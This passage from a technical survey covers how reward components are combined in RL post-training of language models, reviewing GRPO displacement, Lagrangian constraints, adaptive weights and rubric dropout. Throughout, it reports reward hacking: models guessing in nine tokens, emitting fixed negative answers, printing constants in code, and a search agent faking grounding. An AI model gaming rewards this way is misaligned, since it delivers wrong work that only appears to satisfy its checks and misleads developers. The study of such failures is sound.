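The model omits two ways in which real training could do better. It fixes the success rate, so the policy cannot narrow the gap by improving at mathematics. It also includes no type of response that is reliably both short and correct. Short solutions that were right 60% of the time would average 0.80 and easily beat the guess. The theorem therefore describes what happens if training never finds such solutions.

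### Why a small weight can fail under GRPO

Giving brevity a smaller weight fixes the problem in terms of expected reward. If correctness has weight 1 and brevity has weight w, a worked solution has an expected reward of 0.91 + 0.1w and a guess has 0.1 + w, so the worked solution scores higher if w is below 0.9. In general, w must be below ρ. A weight of 0.1 should therefore protect correctness on every prompt where worked solutions succeed more than a tenth of the time.

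When no response in a group is correct, GRPO cancels the effect of giving brevity a small weight, because it divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. Suppose brevity has weight w, all eight responses are wrong and two are brief. The brief ones score w and the others 0, so the mean is 0.25w and the standard deviation is 0.43w. Each brief response gets an advantage of 0.75w/0.43w = 1.73, whether w is 1 or 0.001. Any positive weight therefore gives brevity its full influence in such groups, which are most common on the hardest prompts.

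Li and colleagues calculated the largest weight on brevity that still leads to worked solutions, for the case where no response can pass both checks.

| Success rate of worked solutions | Limit by expected reward | Limit under GRPO, starting with 85% worked solutions | Limit under GRPO, starting with 60% guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
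| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | below 0.001 |

With GRPO, the weight can be larger on easy prompts than expected reward would suggest, because when most of a group is correct, GRPO strongly suppresses a lone guess even if it scores only slightly less. On hard prompts the weight must be far smaller, and at a success rate of 0.2 even 0.001 is too large from either starting point. Training sets usually mix easy and hard prompts, so no single weight is safe for all of them.

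The limit returns to ρ if training skips the division by the standard deviation, as in the variant Dr. GRPO. A natural remedy is therefore to combine Dr. GRPO with a small weight on the easy component, but Li and colleagues tested Dr. GRPO only with equal weights.

### Training runs in mathematics and programming

To see whether language models behave like the model, Li and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 30 billion parameters. Most runs combined correctness with one of four add-on rewards:

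- **Brief:** a mathematics response has fewer than 200 tokens.
- **Negative:** the final answer is below zero, as it should be for about 5% of the problems.
- **Fast:** a program runs in under 60 milliseconds.
- **Immediate exit:** a program finishes in under 3 milliseconds, which no correct program in the set manages.

The two smallest Qwen models trained for 500 steps on hard problems from the Big-Math dataset, with a limit of 512 tokens per response. The table shows pass@4, the share of 1,498 held-out problems that a model solves in at least one of four attempts. The Lagrangian method raises the weight on the add-on while fewer than half of the responses earn it, and lowers the weight otherwise.

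| Training signal | Brief, 1.7B | Brief, 4B | Negative, 1.7B | Negative, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.140 | 0.076 | 0.140 | 0.076 |
| Correctness alone | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.481 | 0.634 |
| Equal weights | 0.138 | 0.220 | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| Equal weights, Dr. GRPO | 0.174 | 0.212 | 0.036 | 0.039 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.202 | 0.213 | 0.040 | 0.616 |
| Each component normalised (MO-GRPO) | 0.151 | 0.217 | 0.033 | 0.021 |
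| Lagrangian | 0.140 | 0.222 | 0.035 | 0.040 |

In most of the brevity runs, the models ended up writing nine-token responses that contained only a guess, whereas the 4-billion-parameter model trained on correctness alone used 310 tokens. With the negative-answer reward and equal weights, the models gave a negative answer almost every time. One published response has a sentence of apparent reasoning followed by a fixed negative number.

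The 4-billion-parameter model scored higher after training with equal weights on correctness and brevity (0.220) than before training (0.076), probably because of the token limit. Before training, its responses averaged 497 of the 512 tokens allowed, so many must have stopped before reaching an answer, and even a guess is better than no answer. The correctness reward may therefore have favoured guesses too early in these runs. But training on correctness alone went on to produce worked solutions, so the brevity reward was still the reason the model ended up guessing under equal weights.

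The clear exception is the 4-billion-parameter model trained with the negative-answer reward and weights of 0.9 and 0.1. It scored 0.616, close to the 0.634 for correctness alone, and only 4.1% of its answers were negative. This may be because stronger models produce fewer groups without a correct response. After training on correctness alone, all four attempts failed on 37% of held-out problems for this model and 52% for the smaller one. The same weights failed with the brevity reward, perhaps because short guesses earn more reward than negative answers do. Short guesses were right about a fifth of the time, compared with about 3% for answers from the collapsed negative-answer run.

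For the smaller model and negative answers, Li and colleagues tried weights on the add-on from 0.1 to 0.5. A smaller weight delayed the collapse, but by the end every run gave almost only negative answers and got 2–3% of them right, compared with 31% when training on correctness alone. A KL penalty did not solve the problem either. With equal weights and a coefficient of 0.01, the models still collapsed, and with a coefficient of 1 they barely learned anything. Li and colleagues tried no values in between.

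Programming gave similar results. Training with equal weights on correctness and speed lowered the 1.7-billion-parameter model's pass@4 from 0.176 to 0.096, while training on correctness alone raised it from 0.176 to 0.325. In a published example, a program from the model trained with equal weights printed a constant without reading the input. For the 4-billion-parameter model, pass@4 fell from 0.459 to 0.350 with equal weights and rose from 0.459 to 0.593 with correctness alone. Rewarding an immediate exit reduced pass@4 to zero for the smaller model and 0.108 for the larger.

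### Why a collapsed run does not recover

Yuan and colleagues describe how an early lead for the easy components can become permanent. In their mathematics run with equal weights, the total reward rose between steps 35 and 40 even though accuracy fell. Format and brevity together gained 0.696 while accuracy lost 0.168, so accuracy would have needed more than four times the weight of either other component for this change to lower the total reward.

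Wrong answers that were short and well formatted soon dominated the responses. Many groups then contained no correct response for GRPO to reinforce. Yuan and colleagues call this *shortcut lock-in*. Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 55.9% before training to 37.5% after it. Doubling the weight on correctness relative to each of the other components raised the final accuracy to 45.9%.

The Lagrangian runs of Li and colleagues are stronger evidence of lock-in. Once more than half of the responses earned the add-on, its weight fell to zero within about twenty steps, and training continued on correctness alone. At the end of training, the smaller model still gave negative answers 99.9% of the time, even though nothing rewarded them anymore. Removing the faulty incentive did not repair the policy, because the policy no longer produced enough good responses to learn from.

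Lock-in also means that a collapsed policy may not be the best one under its own objective. On Qwen3-4B, training with equal weights for correctness and brevity ended with all responses brief and 20.7% of them correct, a total of 1.207 if each component counts for 1. Li and colleagues trained another copy with a gate that credits brevity only when the answer is right, and 33.2% of its responses were both brief and correct. If that model guessed whenever a solution approached 200 tokens, all its responses would be brief and at least 33.2% would be correct, for a total of at least 1.332. This policy would score higher under the equal-weight objective than guessing every time, but training did not find it. Badly chosen component weights are therefore only part of the explanation, and a developer who notices the problem late may have to return to an earlier checkpoint as well as change those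 weights.

### A search agent with five components

Li and colleagues built their add-ons to provoke a failure, whereas Verma's practitioner book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (2026) reports an unplanned one. The book gives the fuller history of the search agent whose reward held near 0.50 while its answers became worse. The agent, a 4-billion-parameter model, answered questions by searching a fixed copy of Wikipedia. Its reward was the sum of two scores, F1 (the overlap between its answer and the reference answer) and *grounding* (the overlap between its answer and the retrieved text), minus penalties for the number of searches, repeated searches and malformed tool calls.

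The agent was still doing well at step 500. By step 1,000 its rate of exactly correct answers had dropped by about seven points, although its grounding score was about 88% and it searched only about once per question. It earned credit for searching little and for appearing to cite evidence, whether or not its answer was right. Verma places the turning point at step 1,302, when training broke down and responses ran into the length limit, but accuracy had already been falling for some time. Doubling the limit did not help, and training broke down again at step 1,416.

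Verma then multiplied the four behavioural terms by F1 × sigmoid(F1), which is 0 for a completely wrong answer and 0.73 for a perfect one. Good search habits now counted only to the extent that the answer was correct, and Verma reports that the hacking stopped.

It is less certain that the sum caused the final breakdown. In a later comparison without the gate, the agent's performance declined but training did not break down, though that run apparently added a method for keeping the policy's outputs varied. The measurements are also rough. Some early evaluations used about 36 questions per dataset, so a score could be off by 16 percentage points. Two later evaluations of the same model, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%. The case makes displacement plausible outside a designed test but does not reliably measure its size.

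### Cases where several rewards help

An easy component can stabilise training on a hard one. In Verma's project, rewarding correctness alone did worse than combining it with other components. The agent searched more and more without answering better, and training collapsed by about step 600. Verma's explanation is that once correctness stops distinguishing between responses, the other components still give the agent something to learn from. The search penalty also discouraged pointless searches.

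Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, first trained an image generator on GenEval, which checks whether an image contains what the prompt specifies. The objects appeared, but backgrounds became simple or disappeared. Adding HPS, a model that predicts which images people prefer, kept the objects and restored richer scenes. They report that reward hacking became milder and began later, but did not go away. With long enough training the shortcuts could still dominate, so they recommend early stopping. A KL penalty mostly slowed training, and runs with and without it looked similar at similar rewards.

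Their evidence about hacking consists of example images, but they also measured how each reward changed. These results are for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with CLIP's text-image match score as the third reward.

| Reward | Before training | Trained on that reward alone | Trained on all three equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.201 | 0.976 | 0.924 |
| HPS | 0.175 | 0.364 | 0.313 |
| CLIP | 0.228 | 0.303 | 0.277 |

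Each reward rose less in joint training than when trained alone, but none fell below its starting value. This doesn't contradict the results in mathematics, because the failures differ. Training on GenEval alone harmed a quality that the objective did not include, and HPS partly supplied it. In the mathematics runs, the objective included correctness from the start.

Yuan and colleagues found no displacement in open-ended conversation either. They trained Qwen3-4B on scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence from the reward model ArmoRM. With equal weights, all three scores rose by 18 to 23 points out of 100. The scores were highly correlated, so the model could raise them together. But ArmoRM also scored the final test, so the gains may partly reflect responses that it scores too highly.

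In another run, Yuan and colleagues started with DeepSeek-Math-7B, a model with little training in following instructions. Equal weights on accuracy, format and brevity raised its average accuracy from 8.5% to 15.9%, but the easy components may still have limited the gain. A method that adjusted the weights reached 18.6%, and they did not train the model on correctness alone for comparison. A designer who compares a model only with its starting point can miss gains in accuracy that the easy components prevented.

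### What separates the cases

A large difference in difficulty between components makes displacement more likely. The clearest evidence comes from a single model, Qwen3-4B, which Yuan and colleagues trained with equal weights and tested on three sets of mathematics problems.

| Test set | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 86.4% | 72.0% | 17% |
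| AMC | 55.3% | 33.8% | 39% |
| AIME | 26.0% | 6.8% | 74% |

The model lost a larger share of its accuracy on harder problems. The question-answering runs, which rewarded correctness and good citations, show a similar pattern. Citation scores rose for both models on both datasets. Correctness rose on the easier dataset, where it began at 46–52%, and fell on the harder one, where it began at about 22%.

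When the components are compatible, a model can satisfy the easy one without giving up the hard one. Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on problems that it initially solved 55% of the time. With equal weights on correctness and a limit of 128 tokens, its accuracy stayed between 55% and 62% because it learned to reason within the limit. With the negative-answer reward, accuracy fell to 6%. Training on correctness alone raised accuracy to 77%, so even the compatible component limited accuracy.

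A threshold's compatibility with other components can depend on how strict it is. The limit of 200 tokens left little room for hard problems. When Liu and colleagues trained with a limit of 4,000 tokens, GRPO lost 5 to 9 points on AIME, a real loss but far from a collapse. Yuan and colleagues allowed up to 3,000 tokens in their mathematics run, and the result depended heavily on the training method. GRPO cut average accuracy by 18 points, GDPO by 3, and PPO, an older method that learns to predict rewards instead of comparing responses in a group, by less than 2. PPO also improved format much less than GRPO did. But GDPO improved format and brevity almost as much as GRPO, so a model can collect most of the easy reward without losing much accuracy.

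A run may also be too short to show the problem. Yuan and colleagues saw it by step 40, while Verma's agent was still improving at step 500. With the negative-answer reward, Li and colleagues' largest model, with 30 billion parameters, matched correctness-only training for most of its run, then fell to 4.4% accuracy, compared with 70.8% for correctness-only training. With a limit of 512 tokens, the same model collapsed early to nine-token answers, partly recovered, and finished at 57.9%. Evidently, a model can recover when the added component is compatible, but not when it is incompatible. The late collapse casts some doubt on the exception with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, since that run ended after 500 steps and might have failed later.

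### From synthetic rewards to production training

Li and colleagues use the four add-ons to control how well the rewards fit together, but some add-ons resemble production rewards more than others. No designer would deliberately reward negative answers, though a faulty answer checker might. The runs that reward negative answers show how training finds a loophole, but they provide little evidence about sound components. Brevity and speed are ordinary goals, but the tests make them unusually easy to satisfy, since a nine-token guess or a program that exits at once earns full credit. A limit set separately for each problem, or a score that rises gradually, could give different results.

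It may also be a mistake to add scores for brevity and speed to a score for correctness, because this treats their value as independent of correctness. Token count and running time are accurate measurements, but a student gains little from a short wrong answer, and a fast program that solves nothing is useless. A sum still gives the first full credit for brevity and the second full credit for speed.

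Small models on hard problems are a severe test because they produce many groups with no correct response. A more capable model would produce fewer on the same problems, which should make a small weight safer. But developers often train capable models on harder problems because easy ones no longer teach them anything, so such groups reappear. The size of the model may therefore matter less than how often it succeeds on its training prompts. A developer can measure this by recording the share of groups with no correct response.

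DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on an equally weighted sum of accuracy and format, and the model improved greatly at mathematics, so a simple sum can work at large scale. This fits the other results because the two components are almost fully compatible, as a correct solution needs only a few extra tokens to meet the format. Production objectives may include less compatible components, but developers can stop a run or reweight the components when accuracy falls. The language-model experiments of Li, Yuan and Verma show that displacement can happen in models of up to 30 billion parameters, but cannot show how often it happens in production.

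## Constraints and weights that adjust during training

A designer who only wants most responses to be short can replace the fixed weight on brevity with a *constraint*, such as keeping at least 80% of responses under the length limit while maximising correctness. Write Jᵢ(π) for the average score of policy π on component i. The constrained objective is then:

maximise J₀(π), subject to Jᵢ(π) ≥ θᵢ for every other component i,

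where θᵢ is the threshold for component i. The usual way to train on such an objective gives each constraint a *Lagrange multiplier*, μᵢ ≥ 0, and combines everything in the *Lagrangian*:

L(π, μ) = J₀(π) + Σ μᵢ (Jᵢ(π) − θᵢ).

Training alternates between two updates. The first changes the policy to raise L, with the multipliers acting as weights. The second changes each multiplier to lower L, with step size η:

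μᵢ ← max(0, μᵢ + η(θᵢ − Jᵢ(π))).

Suppose the threshold for brevity is 0.8, the current score is 0.6, the step size is 0.5 and the multiplier is 1.0. The score is 0.2 too low, so the multiplier rises by 0.1 to 1.1. If the score then reaches 0.9 and stays there, the multiplier falls by 0.05 at every update and reaches zero after 22 updates. From then on, brevity adds nothing to the reward unless the score drops below 0.8 again, whereas with a fixed weight it would keep adding to the reward.

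If the multipliers are held fixed, each term μᵢθᵢ is a constant, so maximising L is the same as maximising a weighted sum with the multipliers as weights. The method adds a search for those weights, which can be hard to find by hand. Suppose the model can give either a worked solution, which is right 90% of the time and never brief, or a guess, which is right 10% of the time and always brief. The designer wants half of the responses to be brief. If the weight on brevity is below 0.8, the worked solution always scores higher, and if it is above 0.8, the guess does. At exactly 0.8, every mix of the two scores the same, so no fixed weight makes the model prefer an even mix.

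A KL penalty smooths this jump. With a penalty coefficient of 0.1 and a base model that gives both kinds of response equally often, the trained model guesses 27%, 50% and 73% of the time at weights of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. A fixed weight can now meet the threshold, but the designer has to find it quite precisely, and the right value changes as the model gets better at mathematics.

### Stopping before a component misleads

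Thresholds can also limit over-optimisation. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2024; first posted in 2023) proposed training each component only up to the point where it stops tracking the true objective.

They trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One component, METEOR, measured how closely the wording of the model's reply matched a reference reply. The other measured whether a classifier gave both replies the same intent, such as asking a question. An average of other automatic measures of language quality and diversity stood in for the true objective.

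To find the thresholds, Moskovitz and colleagues first trained on each component alone, without a KL penalty. In both cases the evaluation score rose and then fell. They call the component's score at the peak its *proxy point*. They then plotted the evaluation score against both component scores, fitted a smooth surface, and used the component scores at its highest point as thresholds. These differed from the two separate proxy points, and training with them worked better.

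One component's proxy point depends on the other because a model can reach the same score in different ways. In the mathematics example, keeping 80% of responses under the length limit may be harmless if 90% are also correct. If accuracy has dropped to 20%, the model is probably meeting the limit by guessing.

The most successful objectives kept the policy as close as possible to the initial model while requiring both component scores to reach their proxy points. One version required each score to be at least its proxy point, and the other required the two to be equal. In the equality version, a multiplier can become negative, so training pushes a score back down if it gets too high. Both versions beat training with fixed weights, even though Moskovitz and colleagues allowed the same number of preliminary runs for tuning those weights. The equality version did slightly better, perhaps because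 the other let the intent score rise past its proxy point. The equality version was also more stable than fixed weights when training lasted three times as long.

The thresholds had to be accurate. Setting them 10% too low gave faster early progress but a lower final score, and setting them 10% too high led to over-optimisation. Finding accurate thresholds therefore requires some access to the true objective. A search that adjusted the thresholds within a single run did well with much less computation. However, the range of workable thresholds was small, so the search may have started close to a good pair.

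A component's score is also an indirect sign of whether the component is still reliable. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* that methods like this one keep the policy needlessly close to the initial model because they don't account for which responses the reward model can judge. In their tests, a reward model predicted preferences with 75.9% accuracy when responses used only wording supported by its training data, and 58.1% when they did not. They therefore penalise unsupported wording directly and leave the policy otherwise free to move away from the initial model.

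### A safety threshold, and what an average hides

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) used a constraint to balance helpfulness against harm. Annotators ranked responses separately on the two qualities and labelled each response as safe or harmful. The paper used these data to train a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model whose output is positive for harmful responses. Training then maximised the average reward while keeping the average cost, plus a safety margin, at or below zero.

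A 7-billion-parameter model went through three rounds of this training. Crowdworkers flagged 53.08% of its responses as harmful before training and 2.45% afterwards. When humans judged the responses, its Elo rating, which is computed from head-to-head comparisons, rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, the trained model would win about 89% and 80% of comparisons with the original model. With GPT-4 as judge, the gains were 245 and 268 points.

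The constraint does not account for all of these improvements, because each round also used new preference data, and from the second round researchers added prompts that had provoked harmful responses. A better test of its effect is a comparison with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less, and of 5 or more, improved one quality but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave smaller improvements than Safe RLHF. In Safe RLHF, the multiplier fell once the model met the safety threshold, so training could put more weight on helpfulness. With so few weights tested, though, a better fixed weight may exist.

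Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of zero or less. They constrained the average cost instead, because reinforcement learning has trouble guaranteeing a limit on every response. With an average, safe responses can offset harmful ones. If nine responses have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 6, the average is −0.3, which satisfies a threshold of zero. A safety margin makes the threshold stricter, but safe responses can still offset harmful ones.

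*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) defines safety separately for each prompt and response. If safe responses count as zero instead of negative costs, the average in the example becomes 0.6, which reveals the violation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) addresses a different problem, that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet its constraint. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) also describes a method that constrains the whole distribution of costs.

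Averages are easier to interpret for pass/fail components, because the average is the pass rate. But a pass rate doesn't show which problems the model fails. A model could meet an 80% correctness threshold by solving every problem except the hardest fifth.

### Making multipliers work with GRPO

When no response in a group is correct, GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels a small multiplier on brevity, just as it cancels a small fixed weight. The brevity constraint therefore keeps its full influence in these groups long after the model has satisfied it.

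*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by standardising each component within the group before combining the results with the multipliers. In the earlier group of eight wrong answers, two of them brief, a multiplier of 0.001 then gives each brief answer an advantage of 0.00173 instead of 1.73. The method also expresses constraints as rates of pass/fail events and keeps the weights on the main objective and the constraints summing to 1.

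When scores are combined first, every component shares a divisor that depends on all the multipliers. Within a single group, this divisor scales every component equally, so their claim that changing one multiplier disturbs the balance between the others is not quite right. The divisor does change how strongly different groups affect training, as in the example. Combining first also weakens constraints that responses rarely break, because the scores for those constraints vary less.

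In a simple experiment, an agent had to cross a grid while stepping on lava at most 1% of the time and running low on battery at most 1% of the time. When the scores were combined before being standardised, both violation rates dropped almost to zero and stayed there, although the multipliers were small. When each component was standardised before being combined, the rates rose towards the permitted 1%, and the results varied less across five runs.

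Girgis and colleagues also trained models on school mathematics problems, with brevity as the main objective and constraints on correctness, format and whole-number answers. The table shows accuracy and average response length. PPO-Lagrangian applies multipliers to PPO, and GDPO has no thresholds.

| Method | 1.5B model | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPO | 62.9%, 297 tokens | 77.0%, 330 tokens | 76.8%, 127 tokens |
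| PPO-Lagrangian | 60.4%, 347 tokens | 64.2%, 753 tokens | 89.1%, 328 tokens |
| Constrained GRPO, scores combined first | 64.0%, 247 tokens | 75.1%, 335 tokens | 73.1%, 120 tokens |
| Constrained GRPO, standardised first | 71.2%, 293 tokens | 80.2%, 350 tokens | 88.7%, 257 tokens |

With the smallest model, standardising first gave 8 points more accuracy than GDPO at almost the same length. With the largest model, it gave 12 points more but used twice as many tokens, so some of the gain may come from a different balance between accuracy and length.

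Girgis and colleagues say that correctness still matters above its threshold, but their objective gives no reward for further correct answers once the constraint is satisfied. If another correct answer is always valuable, the designer should make correctness the main objective and put the constraint on brevity.

Their driving experiment shows that a model may not meet a threshold set in training when it faces new situations. They required a 3-billion-parameter model to avoid at-fault collisions, stay on the drivable area and drive in the right direction 99% of the time. On the first stage of a difficult test, its overall score rose from 0.651 to 0.774, while four versions with fixed weights scored between 0.445 and 0.623. But it stayed on the drivable area in 92.8% of scenes, up from 78.9% but still below the required 99%, and it made slightly less progress along its route.

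### Multipliers that overshoot

A multiplier rises as long as the policy violates the constraint, so it peaks when the policy reaches the threshold. The policy then overshoots, the multiplier falls, and the cycle can repeat. Moskovitz and colleagues found that momentum, which carries earlier changes forward into later updates, kept multipliers high for too long after the model met its constraints. They used little momentum and limited the multipliers' range. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends Safe RLHF to models that also process images, smooths the updates with a moving average of the cost.

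An overshoot may also do permanent damage. In the Lagrangian runs of Li, Woo and colleagues, the collapsed model did not recover even when the multiplier fell to zero.

The usual theory guarantees only that the average of the policies over training approaches the solution, but developers deploy the last policy. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) points out that averaging the policies of a large model is impractical.

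*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) uses a type of game to illustrate the problem. In the simplest case, one player chooses x to maximise xy and the other chooses y to minimise it. The solution is x = y = 0. If both players follow their gradients with a step size of 0.1, they spiral outward, moving 0.5% further from the solution each round.

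Their remedy is to predict the next policy and the next multiplier, then update each against the prediction of the other. In the game, this eventually brings the players about 0.5% closer in each round. Li, Ju and Shroff prove that the last policy converges to the optimum if training can assign any probabilities to the responses. For a neural network, it converges to a region around the optimum, whose size depends on estimation errors and on which policies the network can represent. The guarantee therefore applies to the model that developers deploy, but only approximately.

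The danger is smaller than in the game when training includes a KL penalty. If the first player incurs a penalty of (c/2)x², ordinary updates also spiral inwards, as long as the step size is smaller than c. The prediction step should therefore matter most when the penalty is weak or absent, as it often is in mathematics training.

Designers can also avoid adjusting a multiplier during training. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* uses a fixed penalty that applies only while the average cost exceeds the threshold. In the earlier example of guesses and worked solutions, any penalty above 0.8 makes an even mix the best policy. The designer only has to choose a large enough penalty rather than find an exact value, though the penalty still depends on the average cost.

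### Thresholds that no policy can meet

Li, Ju and Shroff's proof assumes *Slater's condition*, which requires that some policy exceeds every threshold by a margin. If no policy can meet a threshold, its multiplier keeps rising. With a threshold of 0.8, a best possible score of 0.7 and a step size of 0.5, the multiplier rises by at least 0.05 at every update. After 100 updates it has risen by at least 5, so one more brief response counts for more than five correct ones.

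Capping the multiplier limits this growth but still lets one constraint dominate. In the driving experiment, when scores were combined first, the constraint to stay on the drivable area had nearly all the weight, but the policy still missed its target.

Thresholds that are each reasonable may be impossible to meet together. If 80% of responses must be correct and 80% must be brief, at least 60% must be both. When Li, Woo and colleagues trained a model on hard problems and credited brevity only for correct answers, just 33% of its responses were both correct and brief.

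A designer can safely set a threshold slightly below the base model's score, since the base model already meets it. For example, the designer could maximise brevity on condition that accuracy falls by no more than one percentage point. Higher thresholds need a trial run to show that some policy can reach them.

### Weights that follow the scores

Yuan and colleagues adjust the weights without any thresholds. Their method, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), gives more weight to components that have low scores, vary a lot or have stopped improving. For each component i it tracks a moving average of the score, mᵢ, its standard deviation within batches, sᵢ, and the latest change in the moving average, Δᵢ. With m̄ as the mean of the mᵢ across the K components and the default settings, it computes three quantities:

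- shortfall: Sᵢ = softplus(5(m̄ − mᵢ))
- volatility: Vᵢ = 1 + sᵢ/mᵢ
- progress: Pᵢ = softplus(−5Δᵢ)

The function softplus(z) = log(1 + e^z) is always positive and increases with z. The new weight is

wᵢ = K SᵢVᵢPᵢ / Σⱼ SⱼVⱼPⱼ,

so the weights always average 1. Suppose accuracy is 0.3, format and brevity are both 0.9, all three are pass/fail scores, and none is changing. Accuracy then gets a weight of 2.60 and the others get 0.20 each. That is 13 times each of the others, well above the factor of about four needed to stop the total reward from rising as accuracy fell in their equal-weight run.

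For pass/fail components, the volatility term mostly reinforces the shortfall. If a component has pass rate p, sᵢ/mᵢ is roughly √((1 − p)/p), which depends only on p, so a component whose pass rate stays at 0.3 still counts as volatile.

These results are for Qwen3-4B, averaged over three mathematics test sets. The two simpler adaptive rules raise the weight of components that are improving fastest or that have low scores.

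| Training | Accuracy | Format | Brevity | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Fixed equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| More weight on improving components | 51.2 | 95.6 | 95.5 | 80.7 |
| More weight on low scores | 43.5 | 97.0 | 96.9 | 79.2 |
| AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

AMRP was the only method in the table to improve accuracy. On the hardest test set, AIME, it raised accuracy from 26.0% to 32.0%, whereas fixed weights sharply lowered it. Format and brevity rose less, because longer solutions often reached the token limit before the model finished them in the required format.

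The model trained with fixed weights has a higher plain average than the AMRP model, and both simpler rules have higher averages still. AMRP is better only if correctness matters more than format and brevity. Prioritising correctness is sensible for mathematics, but the designer has to make that choice because the method has no information about which component matters most.

The size of the gain also depends on the settings. Across the settings Yuan and colleagues tried, accuracy ranged from 54.5% to 60.7%, and the default scored highest. Every setting beat fixed weights by a wide margin, but the worst was slightly less accurate than the untrained model. Removing any one of the three signals reduced accuracy to between 56.3% and 57.1%.

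Adaptive weights helped less when there was less displacement to correct. AMRP raised accuracy from 52.5% to 57.2% when combined with GDPO and from 54.3% to 57.8% with PPO. In open-ended conversation, where the three scores tended to rise together, it raised their average by only 0.6 points over fixed weights.

A component can also score poorly because its measurement is faulty. Suppose a designer adds a faulty judge of explanations that passes only 2% of responses. If accuracy scores 0.6, format and brevity each score 0.9, and no score is changing, AMRP gives the judge 93% of the total weight and accuracy 5%. Training then concentrates on whatever satisfies the judge. Yuan and colleagues warn that their method does not check whether the rewards are valid. A designer should therefore investigate any component whose weight keeps rising, and limit how high any weight can go.

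### Rewarding a random part of a checklist

Experiments with rubrics suggest that concentrating reward on a few criteria can worsen results. A rubric is a checklist of criteria for a prompt, and a language model acts as a judge of which criteria a response meets. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics and assessed it with a stronger judge not used in training. Over the last third of training, the stronger judge gave an average score of 28.2% with the rubric's ordinary weights and 27.0% with a method that gave more weight to the criteria on which responses differed most.

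The paper's own method removes a random part of each rubric at every training step, always leaving at least three criteria. It scores all responses to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them fairly. The judge assesses the full rubric anyway, so the method needs no extra judging.

On average, dropping criteria only rescales the score differences between responses, so it does not change their ranking. But it adds noise, especially for a response whose advantage depends on a single heavily weighted criterion. A stock phrase that satisfies one criterion gets no credit at steps where that criterion is missing, while a response that is better in many ways still scores well. Yang and colleagues offer this as a plausible explanation but do not claim to have established it.

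The table shows the stronger judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model on new medical and science tests.

| Criteria dropped | Medical: best score | Medical: average over steps 400–600 | Science: best score | Science: average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

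Dropout slowed over-optimisation but did not prevent it. On the science test, the model trained with half its criteria dropped still lost 16 points from its peak, compared with 22 without dropout. Stopping at the best checkpoint would have helped more than dropout, but finding that checkpoint requires a judge that costs 20 times as much to run. On the medical rubrics, dropping 60% of the criteria gave a slightly worse result than dropping none. Yang and colleagues ran each condition only once, so the smaller differences may be noise.

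Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria express the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed only 12.5% of the time. *Block Dropout*, which removes similar criteria as a unit, raises that chance to 50%. It further improved the stronger judge's score in both subjects and at all three model sizes tested.

Random removal suits long checklists in which no single criterion is essential. In the three-component mathematics objective, it would sometimes remove correctness and reward short, tidy, wrong answers. The designer would have to keep correctness in every update, or protect it with a gate or a strict priority order.

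## Gates, priority orders and groups of criteria that must hold together

Under a weighted sum, a response can make up for a wrong answer by being short and tidy. Other aggregation rules limit or prevent this. The table applies several of them to three answers, each scored from 0 to 1 on correctness and on readability.

| Rule | Right but hard to read (0.9, 0.2) | Wrong but clear (0.2, 1.0) | Balanced (0.6, 0.5) |
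|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.10 | 1.20 | 1.10 |
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Product | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Sum of square roots | 1.40 | 1.45 | 1.48 |
| Sum of log-sigmoids | −1.65 | −1.59 | −1.21 |
| Soft minimum | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.54 |
| Priority order, correctness first | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| Priority order, correctness threshold of 0.5 | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |

The sum ranks the wrong answer first. The five rules below it all rank the balanced answer first, but three of them still rank the wrong answer above the one that is right but hard to read. These five rules reward balance but treat the components alike, and only the priority orders take into account which component matters more.

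### Rules that reward balance

The minimum depends only on the weakest component, while the product depends on all of them. The gain in the product from improving one component is proportional to the product of the others. For the answer that is right but hard to read, an extra 0.1 of readability adds 0.09 to the score, whereas an extra 0.1 of correctness adds only 0.02.

The square root is a *concave* function, one that flattens as the score rises. Raising a score from 0.2 to 0.3 adds 0.10 to the total, while raising it from 0.9 to 1.0 adds only 0.05. A gain in one component can still make up for a loss in another, but each further loss takes a larger gain to offset.

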